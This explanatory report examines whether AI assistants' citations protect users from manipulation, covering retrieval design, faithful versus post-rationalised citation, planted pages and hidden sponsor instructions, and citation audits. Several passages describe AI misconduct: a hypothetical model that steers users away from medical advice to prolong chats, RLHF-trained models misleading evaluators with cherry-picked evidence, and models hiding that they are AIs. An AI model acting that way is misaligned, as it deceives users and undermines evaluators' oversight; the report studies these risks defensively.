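# Source disclosure by AI assistants as a safeguard against manipulation

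## How assistants retrieve, use and cite sources

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude can answer a question from what its language model learned in training, or from documents that the surrounding software fetches after the user asks. When it fetches documents, it usually shows links to some of them beside the answer. *Source disclosure* means showing a reader which retrieved inputs an answer drew on, by citation, list, quotation or numerical score. It can protect against manipulation because a reader who learns that a recommendation came from the seller's own website can discount it. But this works only if the sources shown are the ones that shaped the answer and someone looks at them.

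### From question to answer

The standard design is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A system fetches documents for a question and puts them into the model's *context*, which is all the text the model receives when it writes, including instructions. The model then writes an answer from the documents. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to work at Facebook in 2020. In the simplest arrangement it describes, the software joins the retrieved text to the question as ordinary input. Retrieval adds to the model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. The model can still use that knowledge when it has retrieved documents, and this causes most problems with citations.

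Google's developer guide to the search tool for its Gemini models uses the example of a user asking who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. The model first determines whether a search could improve the answer. It then writes and runs one or more search queries, here "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". It uses the results to compose a reply saying that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final and took a record fourth title. The reply includes two annotations that link parts of the text to web addresses. The sentence about the final links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence about the fourth title links to UEFA, the sport's European governing body. The sample output shows the query and the two cited addresses, but doesn't list the other search results.

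An assistant in search mode first decides whether to search, and it does not always do so. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs recorded no web visit for 15.6% of them.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes every stage of a research system, which shows what "processing the results" can involve. The researchers split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page title in front of each chunk. For every question, a word-matching formula called BM25 picked out 30 chunks. A neural ranking model reordered them, and the top five went into the context with the question. The answering model, Cohere's Command R+, then predicted which documents were relevant,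 predicted which ones to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote an answer with them.

Twenty-five of the 30 retrieved chunks therefore never reached the model that wrote the answer. Commercial systems follow a less fixed sequence and can repeat steps. OpenAI's *Web search* guide describes models that search, open a page, look for a phrase inside it and refine the search as they read, with a separate setting for how much of the results the model receives. In both cases, the software does much of the selecting for the reader, while someone using a traditional results page does more of it themselves. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted an average of 4.3 distinct web addresses per response from AI search engines, against 10.3 from traditional ones.

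### Citations written with the answer and citations added later

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that generate text and citations together in one pass from systems that draft the answer first and attach or check citations in a second pass.

With Anthropic's *Citations* feature, a developer supplies documents, the software splits them into sentences, and the model produces citations in a standard format as it writes. The software then converts each citation into a quotation and a pointer to its location. Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid, so the quoted passage is in the document. This rules out invented references but doesn't show how the passage contributed to the answer.

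Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* tool takes a finished piece of writing and up to 200 reference texts, and returns a support score between 0 and 1, with citations for each sentence that the references fully support. Google Cloud notes that the writing can also be "a human-generated blurb", which shows why these citations cannot record what a model used. If a person typed "Titanic was directed by James Cameron" from memory and a model wrote the same sentence after reading a film encyclopedia, the tool would receive identical inputs and could not tell the two cases apart. Wallat and colleagues call citations from a separate, later retrieval step "unfaithful to the model by design". That step may return a page the model did read, but only by chance.

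Google has been fairly open with ordinary users that Gemini's links may not show where a response came from. In 2024, its help page for Gemini's "double-check" button warned that the linked page was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The current page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, says only that the links may include content related to parts of the response.

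Citations added after an answer is written can still draw on evidence of how the model produced it. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes post-hoc methods that trace sources from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) or from its attention patterns. Other methods, known as ablation, remove a passage and check whether the answer changes. A search based only on the finished wording provides no such evidence. Citing while writing doesn't guarantee it either, since Wallat and colleagues say only that such citations *may* reflect the model's actual process.

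Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses, and their measures provide decent support for this. On ALCE, a standard benchmark, the advanced post-hoc method recovered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for the single-pass method. Human annotators judged 78% of post-hoc answers fully backed by their sources, against 69%. Nearly all of these tests used one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. A bigger problem is that the comparison measured only speed and whether the citations were correct, not whether the model relied on the cited sources. A hospital or law firm that followed the recommendation could end up with citations that are better for checking facts but worthless as a record of what influenced the answer.

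### Support, influence and faithful citation

A passage *supports* a statement if it says what the statement says. Researchers often call this citation correctness. A passage *influenced* a statement if changing the passage would have changed the statement, or the way the model reached it. Wallat and colleagues require both before they call a citation faithful. Take a generated statement *s* and the set *A* of documents that the system retrieved as context. A citation of document *a* for *s* is a *faithful citation* if:

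1. *a* belongs to *A*;
2. *a* supports *s*;
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" Its context holds one document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and another stating that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But a language model hardly needs a document to answer this question, so it may have produced "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then cited the document because the two agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. A user cannot tell these cases apart by reading the answer or opening the link, because both are the same in each case and the document does say that Berlin is the capital.

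Other combinations are easier to catch. If a model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong, and a careful reader will notice. A document can also shape an answer without containing the statement it is cited for. For example, a page of slanted product copy might influence the tone of a whole comparison without supporting any sentence in it.

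Like a careful reader, a program that checks whether a source supports a claim cannot detect a post-rationalised citation, because the source does support the claim, as *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out. Yet most evaluations score support. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found that the papers introducing three models trained to search as they reason (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) all reported answer quality, but none reported how many citations were faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a "critical, unverified assumption". Some earlier work uses "faithfulness" to mean what this report calls support.

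Influence is harder to observe, but *Cited but Unused* gives it a working definition by editing the evidence. In the German example, the experimenter would replace "Berlin" with, say, "Hamburg" throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and ask again. A model that now answers "Hamburg" was using its context, and one that still answers "Berlin" was using its memory. If it gives both or neither, the experimenter discards the case. The procedure is clean, but it does not quite capture the third condition above. Wallat and colleagues note that a model that had relied on a document might turn to other evidence or to memory once that document is altered. Answering "Berlin" after the edit is therefore good evidence of what the model does when document and memory conflict, but somewhat weaker evidence of what it did when they agreed. Using a different test, Wallat and colleagues found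 post-rationalised citations, and the rate depended heavily on which document they altered.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents similar ideas under other names. The paper notes that two research communities were using "attribution" for unrelated techniques. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that match an output exactly, paraphrase it or logically imply it. *Contributive* attribution gives a source a score from 0 to 1 for how important it was to the model in producing the output.

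Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would corroborate a statement whichever model produced it, which explains much of the difficulty with citations. Contributive attribution, by contrast, always concerns a particular model and rests on a counterfactual. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Under one of their measures, a source contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the retrained model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance.

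Their formal definition limits contributive attribution to training data, so applying it to retrieved passages is an extension. It is a natural one, and they sketch it in an appendix, where the question becomes what the model would have written if the source had been missing from the context. Answering this takes much less compute than answering the same question about training data, because leaving out a passage means running the model again, while leaving out a training document means, strictly speaking, retraining it. With this extension, a faithful citation is both corroborative and contributive for a passage the system retrieved.

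### What an interface could disclose

"Showing the sources" can mean at least five things, and developers already differ over which of them they offer.

1. Everything the system retrieved. OpenAI offers developers a list of all the addresses its model consulted, and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. xAI's *Citations* guide describes a similar list, which includes pages that the software examined and set aside as irrelevant. Outsiders have to take completeness on trust. Strauss and colleagues suspected OpenAI of trimming its logs in 2025, partly because 7% of the citations from its GPT-4o models pointed to addresses that the logs did not contain. Citing from memory would also explain that figure.

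2. The passages placed in the context. An address identifies a page, while the model may have received three paragraphs of it, so disclosure at this level would have to reproduce the text. Some of that text lies beyond the reach of any citation. Anthropic lets developers attach a title and a background note to each document, which the model receives but cannot cite. The note in Anthropic's own sample code reads "This is a trustworthy document."

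3. The passages cited. This is what most users see, and it is a selection. Perplexity's Sonar models, in the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), an audit of more than 167,000 citation entries, concludes that displayed citations cannot on their own establish everything a system retrieved.

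4. Measured influence, meaning a score for how much each passage contributed to the answer. The citation features described above return addresses, quotations and positions in the text, which is a different kind of information. Strauss and colleagues want providers to adopt a standard trace of each query, retrieval, re-ranking and citation, with a relevance score for every document. That would cover much of the ground, but a relevance score records how well a page matched the query before the model wrote a word, and a highly relevant page may have changed nothing.

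5. The hidden instructions or sponsorship behind the answer. An operator's instructions sit in the context alongside the retrieved passages, yet nobody retrieved them, and a list of links will not include them. Telling users what someone has instructed the assistant to make them believe or do is *intent disclosure*, a separate practice from source disclosure.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means steering what a user believes or does through an influence on the answer that the user cannot see and would discount if they could. Honest error does not count, so an assistant that repeats an outdated page misleads its user but does not manipulate them. An answer can be manipulative even if everything in it is true. Four hypothetical cases, all about a pill for tiredness, show different ways the influence can enter an answer.

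With a *planted source*, the manufacturer publishes a page that looks like an independent clinic's review and ranks its own pill first. The assistant finds the page, relies on it and cites it, so the citation is fully faithful as Wallat and colleagues define the term.

*Biased selection among true sources* can mislead users without any fake pages. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to as many as 100 allowed domains, or block as many as 100. OpenAI's own example is a legitimate use, limiting a question about a diabetes drug to bodies such as the World Health Organization. But the operator of a health assistant could use the same setting to exclude sites that report a drug's failed trials, and every sentence and citation in the answer would still be accurate.

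With a *sponsor's instruction*, the manufacturer pays the operator to add a hidden instruction for the assistant to bring up the pill whenever a user mentions feeling tired. The model can then look for genuine pages that support this predetermined recommendation.

Finally, a *model can steer the user on its own*, without an outsider planting or paying for anything. Suppose training rewarded a model for prolonging conversations. A user asks whether to see a doctor about months of tiredness, and the model barely mentions the retrieved passages that advise a visit, brings up the pill, and offers to talk it through. The bias comes from a disposition in the model's parameters, so there is no document or instruction behind it that an interface could list.

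## Why disclosure might expose manipulation, and what it depends on

Take the fake clinic review again. The manufacturer has planted it, and an assistant has relied on it to recommend a pill for tiredness. Source disclosure protects the reader only if four things happen:

1. *Disclosure.* The interface shows the reader the planted page.
2. *Inspection.* The reader opens it.
3. *Recognition.* The reader sees that something is wrong with it.
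4. *Response.* The reader stops believing the recommendation, or reports the page to someone who can act.

Disclosure rules outside computing, such as those for nutrition labels and school report cards, depend on similar steps and often fail at one of them. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen transparency policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

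### The chance of catching a manipulated answer

The probability that all four things happen is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(caught) = P(disclosed) × P(inspected | disclosed) × P(recognised | inspected) × P(response | recognised)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the interface lists the planted page 80% of the time, 5% of readers open a listed page, 30% of those who open it see the problem, and half of those change their minds or report it. Then

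P(caught) = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006

so disclosure protects six readers in every 1,000. Perfect disclosure would raise this to 7.5. Getting 20% of readers to open the page, with disclosure still at 80%, would raise it to 24. A developer whose citations are already fairly accurate therefore gains little by perfecting them while few people look.

The probabilities have to be conditional because people who open sources are probably more suspicious than other readers, and so more likely to spot a fake. Improving one step can also weaken another. Norval et al. (2022) note that too much information can make a disclosure harder to understand, so an interface that listed every page the system retrieved might improve disclosure but hinder inspection and recognition.

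The formula counts only the readers who catch the problem through the sources. A pharmacist might reject the recommendation without opening anything.

### Early arguments from WebGPT and GopherCite

The case for having language models cite sources began with the need to help paid evaluators catch unintentional errors. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and answer questions from them, using people's comparisons of the answers to guide the training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued that evaluators would find it very hard to establish whether an arbitrary claim is true, but much easier to judge whether a set of sources supports it. Clear instructions are also easier to write for the second task, so evaluators agree more often. Ordinary users can also check the sources themselves.

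OpenAI paid evaluators to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, a check that ordinary readers have to do unpaid. The evaluators did not have to do independent research, and a comparison took about ten minutes on average. Even so, for most of the project they could skip every step except the final rating in 90% of tasks.

A few months later DeepMind built GopherCite, which puts a word-for-word quotation beside its answer so the reader can check a short passage instead of a whole page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that raters found the answers plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation.

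Both teams warned that models could learn to exploit this arrangement. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". GopherCite's design shows how this could happen. The model wrote its answer first, then a quotation to support it. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers raters would prefer, and its scores guided the training. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so if the next paragraph contradicted the quotation, it could not lower the answer's score for that.

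An exact quotation can also come from a source that is wrong, or that the model has misread. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of approved websites would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim. Both teams suggested debate, in which one model looks for evidence against another's answer.

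Later researchers have tested the worry about cherry-picking. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. After RLHF, evaluators accepted wrong answers 65% of the time, up from 41%, and the model had learned to defend some wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

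Faults in the training code make these results less reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never received the passage. When they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They re-ran only one of the original set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The argument in *WebGPT* therefore still holds, but Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

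### What a list of sources can reveal

Disclosure is most likely to expose manipulation when it comes from a planted page. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that content placed on platforms that AI search engines tend to cite can enter both the citations and the text of their answers. The citation then leads the reader to the planted page, but the reader still has to recognise that it was planted. A manufacturer promoting a pill through a fake clinic can give the clinic a plausible name and a tidy website, and leave its own name off the page, so the link doesn't reveal who paid for the text. Disclosure can also fail if the model relied on the clinic's fake review but cited a hospital page that happened to mention the same pill.

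Biased selection among true sources is harder to catch, because a list of the sources an answer used does not show what the system left out. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) illustrates how much can go missing without any manipulation. The systems retrieved about 3.5 relevant passages per query, of which GPT-4o cited 48.5% and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B cited 27.4%. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the statements a good answer needed, while everything retrieved covered 40.7%. Showing readers the full retrieved list would have closed some of this gap, but not the remaining 59%, which the search had not found. An operator who blocks sites that report a drug's failed trials creates the same kind of gap on purpose.

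A list of sources can look balanced even when the answer isn't. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave language models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event for each of 1,907 questions. The answers reproduced slanted facts from some leanings more than others, although the leaning that models favoured most varied between model generations. A reader who saw links to all three articles would have no obvious reason to suspect a slant. Even the study's annotators, who could see paragraphs from the other two articles, reached only moderate agreement on which facts were slanted.

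A sponsor's instruction can change an answer without changing its sources. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, they asked for a summary twice, once with a neutral system message (the operator's standing instruction) and once with a message that gave the model an institutional goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even for the model whose selection shifted most, the average change was less than a tenth of one fact per answer. But with the goal, favourable facts tended to come earlier, and models described the evidence in ways that suited the goal. *JANUS* gives the example of calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". If each fact had carried a citation, the two versions would have had nearly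 identical source lists.

Asking the assistant about its instructions may not help either. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested a simpler question, whether systems would disclose that they were AIs, and found that text systems did so less than 1.5% of the time when operators told them to hide it. A sponsor could presumably add a similar instruction to hide the sponsorship.

When a model steers the user on its own, there is no manipulating input to disclose, so the first probability in the formula is zero. The sources can still help indirectly. In the earlier example of a model that plays down advice to see a doctor, a reader who opened the retrieved pages would find that several recommend a visit, and might wonder why the answer barely mentioned it. The same comparison could expose a sponsor's slant. But the reader would have to read several pages closely and compare their emphasis with the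 answer's, which is much more work than noticing that a link goes to the seller's website. The interface would also have to show the pages that the answer played down.

### Recognising the problem and correcting the belief

True but misleading statements are hard to identify, even for judges looking for them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had human and AI judges label conversations in which a human or an AI tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer. Both kinds of judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. However, persuaders used misleading statements without also using false ones in only 1.4% of conversations, so a reader who checked the facts would usually have had a false statement to find. Unlike the persuaders in the experiment, a commercial sponsor has legal and reputational reasons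 to avoid outright lies.

Accurate claims can also move people towards false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the model still raised belief in the theory by 4.55 points on a 100-point scale. A fact-checking model rated about 6% of GPT-4o's claims as clearly false, so the selective use of true claims may not explain the whole rise.

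The same experiments give some reason for optimism about the response step, because people can evidently change their minds once they know what was wrong. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But these participants were told about the deception and had it explained in detail, whereas a reader who opens a citation has to discover it and work out what follows from it. Rebutting false claims is also less useful when every claim in the answer was true.

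### One reader and 5,000 readers

So far the calculation has been about a single reader. Disclosure might still work for a population if one person who spots the planted page can get it removed for everyone else. If *n* readers each have an independent probability *q* of noticing and reporting it, the probability of at least one report is

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 5,000 readers and an invented *q* of 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Someone will almost certainly report the manipulation, even though each reader has only a one in a thousand chance of noticing and reporting it. But there is a 50% chance that nobody will have reported the page by the time 693 people have received the answer, and those people may already have bought the pill.

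Economists and lawyers have made a similar argument about contracts. The "informed minority" hypothesis holds that a few careful buyers are enough to keep sellers from using unfair terms, even if everyone else ignores the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it. If 0.15% of readers opened a planted source, and the invented 30% and 50% from the earlier example applied to the later steps, the chance of at least one report among 5,000 readers would drop to about 68%.

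*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software company PC Pitstop included a clause in its licence agreement offering a reward to users who read it and got in touch. It took four months for one of its many users to claim the $1,000 prize.

The 99.3% figure also depends on three assumptions, and each could easily fail.

The first is that readers must be able to catch the planted page independently of one another. They share the same interface, so if the assistant does not list the page, all 5,000 miss it. If the page has an 80% chance of being listed, and each reader has a 0.1% chance of reporting a listed page, the probability of at least one report falls to about 79%, and adding readers cannot raise it above 80%. A very convincing fake creates a similar problem, because a page that fools one reader is likely to fool others.

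Everyone must also receive the same manipulation. If the 5,000 readers were split evenly among 100 versions of the answer, each relying on a different planted page, the chance that anyone would report a particular page would be about 4.9%. Assistants' citations vary a lot. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) studied an Icelandic information service that, in live use, never cited RÚV, the state broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. In test runs with slightly different settings, RÚV received about 4% of the citations. A reader of one answer would have no reason to notice that RÚV was missing, but someone with a record of all the citations could see it at once.

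Finally, someone has to act on the reports, and they must be able to tell good reports from bad ones. If readers also wrongly reported honest pages at a rate of 0.1%, an honest page with 5,000 readers would attract about five reports, the same as the fake, so a single report would be no evidence of manipulation. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (2014), a review covering 16 experimental evaluations of transparency and accountability schemes, found mixed results. It lists long chains of implementation and the difficulty of collective action among the obstacles.

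Specialists could make population detection work much better than these figures suggest. A rival pill manufacturer, a journalist or a researcher has far more reason to investigate than a tired person looking for advice. One investigator with a 50% chance of exposing the page is as likely to expose it as 693 ordinary readers together, if each reader has a 0.1% chance. But investigators need to see the sources behind other users' answers, and a citation shown only to the user who asked doesn't let them do that.

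### Deterrence and false reassurance

Disclosure could also deter some manipulation before it happens. A manufacturer that expects the fake clinic to be exposed, and fears a fine or a scandal, may decide not to build it. But if the only penalty is that the page disappears from the assistant's results, the manufacturer can publish another one the next day. It may also switch to methods that a source list does not reveal, such as paying the operator for a hidden instruction. Fung and colleagues found that successful transparency policies have to keep ahead of disclosers' efforts to find loopholes.

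Visible sources could also do harm by reassuring people who never open them. Nakano and colleagues warned that users might rely too much on WebGPT's answers, which looked more authoritative partly because of their citations. Under the invented figures above, disclosure protects six readers in 1,000. If citations led seven of the other 994 to accept a manipulated recommendation they would otherwise have doubted, disclosure would leave readers worse off overall. Experiments can test whether citations increase trust in this way.

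Unread disclosures may even weaken the response of people who later discover the deception. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) ran four studies of reactions to contracts obtained by fraud and found that fine print consumers had not read when they signed still had a significant, harmful effect on them once they learned of the fraud. Source lists may not work the same way, but a reader who finds out too late that the clinic was fake might reason that the link was there all along, blame themselves for not clicking it, and never report the page.

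## Audits of citations in working assistants

A citation may link to an error page, or to a real page that does not contain the claim. Auditors measure how often this happens, which shows how much of an answer a reader could check and how much a reader learns from a wrong citation.

### How an audit works

Most audits follow the same procedure:

1. The auditors put a set of questions to each assistant and save the answers with their links.
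2. They split each answer into statements, usually sentences.
3. They open every cited page.
4. A person or a language model compares each statement with the page and decides whether the page supports it.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. Most audits concentrate on the second question. The two standard measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). *Citation recall* is the proportion of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the proportion of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

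Suppose an assistant answers a question about tiredness with four statements and four citations:

| Statement | Cited page | What the page contains |
|---|---|---|
| Iron deficiency can cause tiredness. | A | The whole statement |
| Adults need at least seven hours of sleep, and teenagers need more. | B, C | B covers adults, C covers teenagers |
| An underactive thyroid can cause tiredness. | D | Advice on thyroid surgery, with nothing about tiredness |
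| Most cases clear up within a month. | None | – |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Precision is 3/4, or 75%, because pages A, B and C count towards it and page D does not. Pages B and C each support only half of their statement, but Liu and colleagues count partial citations if together they support the whole statement and no single citation does.

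An assistant can do well on recall and badly on precision, as it would if it attached every page on the internet to every sentence. It can also have perfect precision but low recall, if it cites one page correctly and leaves every other sentence uncited. For someone trying to catch manipulation, recall limits how much of the answer they can check, and precision is the chance that a citation they open supports the claim.

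Neither measure shows whether a statement is true, since the cited page may be wrong. Nor does either measure show whether the page influenced the statement, so a post-rationalised citation scores the same as a faithful one.

### The first audits

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers to 1,450 queries from each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers judged the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, almost the same as in the example above. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%.

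The crowdworkers tended to find answers more useful when the product's citations were less accurate (a correlation of −0.96). This compares the averages of only four products, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Products that copied closely from their sources cited them accurately, whether or not the copied text answered the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. An assistant could therefore raise its citation precision by copying more closely from its sources, even if this made its answers less helpful.

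Checking an answer with citations took a crowdworker about four minutes, which makes large audits expensive. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as the judge instead of crowdworkers. They asked You.com, Perplexity and BingChat 303 questions. For each answer, they built one grid showing which sources each statement cited and another showing which of the listed sources supported it.

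Comparing the grids showed that the products often cited a source that didn't support a statement even when another listed source did, a problem that precision and recall do not isolate. About two-thirds of the citations from You.com and BingChat were accurate, compared with fewer than half of Perplexity's. No listed source supported roughly a quarter of BingChat's relevant statements or about 30% of those from the other two.

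An automated judge also makes mistakes. GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts on the same 100 comparisons, which Venkit and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. That is enough to show a large problem, but not to rank products that score within a few points of each other.

### Deep research agents

Newer audits focus on *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems on the same 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. Three were the ordinary search modes of You.com, Perplexity and BingChat. The other six were GPT-5's deep research and web search modes, the deep research modes of YouChat, Perplexity and Gemini, and Copilot's Think Deeper.

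GPT-5's deep research mode did best: 79.1% of its citations were accurate, and no listed source supported 12.5% of its relevant statements. In GPT-5's ordinary search mode, only 31.4% of citations were accurate. Perplexity's deep research mode had the highest rate of unsupported statements, at 97.5%.

Several of these numbers look suspicious. Three separate measures for GPT-5's deep research mode are all exactly 87.5%, which would be a strange coincidence across 303 questions. Perplexity's deep research answers contained about six citations each, 58% of them accurate, yet on average less than one relevant statement per answer had any support. This is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge had labelled irrelevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. GPT-5 also served as the judge, and the paper reports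 the same 0.62 correlation with human verdicts as the 2024 audit did for GPT-4o, so Venkit and colleagues may not have checked the new judge separately. The audit is decent evidence that unsupported statements were still common in 2025, but it doesn't reliably show which product had the most.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit of 2026 models. The team, from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models on 130 research queries. A program extracted each citation and the sentences it covered, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts.

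| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
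| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Citations from the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models nearly always led to a working page, usually on the right topic, but on average the page supported the claim only about 55% of the time. The other three models, which are open, often failed to produce a cited report at all. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises a similar finding from SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of medical answers, in which valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the models used retrieval.

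The true support rates may be somewhat higher than the table suggests. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they report no rate of agreement. They also ran the models inside their own research agent, so the scores may differ from those of the developers' consumer apps.

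Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate when models could search more. They varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) for two of the models. The cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited claims with a limit of two calls, but only 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when combining so many sources. Readers therefore have the least reason to trust each citation in the longest reports, which also have the most citations to check.

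High failure rates also make manipulation harder to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 100 is manipulated, and that a citation the reader opens fails to support its claim in 90% of manipulated answers. If citations also fail in 45% of honest answers, an answer with a failed citation has only about a 2% chance of being manipulated. If they failed in just 5% of honest answers, that chance would be about 15%. Improving ordinary citation accuracy would therefore make a bad citation a more useful warning, even if it didn't stop manipulators.

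An audit of the finished report cannot show where a citation went wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces these errors in systems where several AI agents pass notes to one another. It compares sentences with the material behind them and separates hallucinations, which are claims that the material does not fully support, from citation errors. One type of citation error occurs when a new sentence drops a citation that the earlier notes gave for the fact. In one of the three systems, hallucinations were the main problem at every agent. In the other two, including Nvidia's AI-Q, citation errors became the main problem at later stages. A dropped citation should be easier to fix than a hallucination, because the system already had the source and only needed to keep track of it.

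### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published an audit called *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. They did not know which assistant had written each one, according to DW, one of the German broadcasters that took part.

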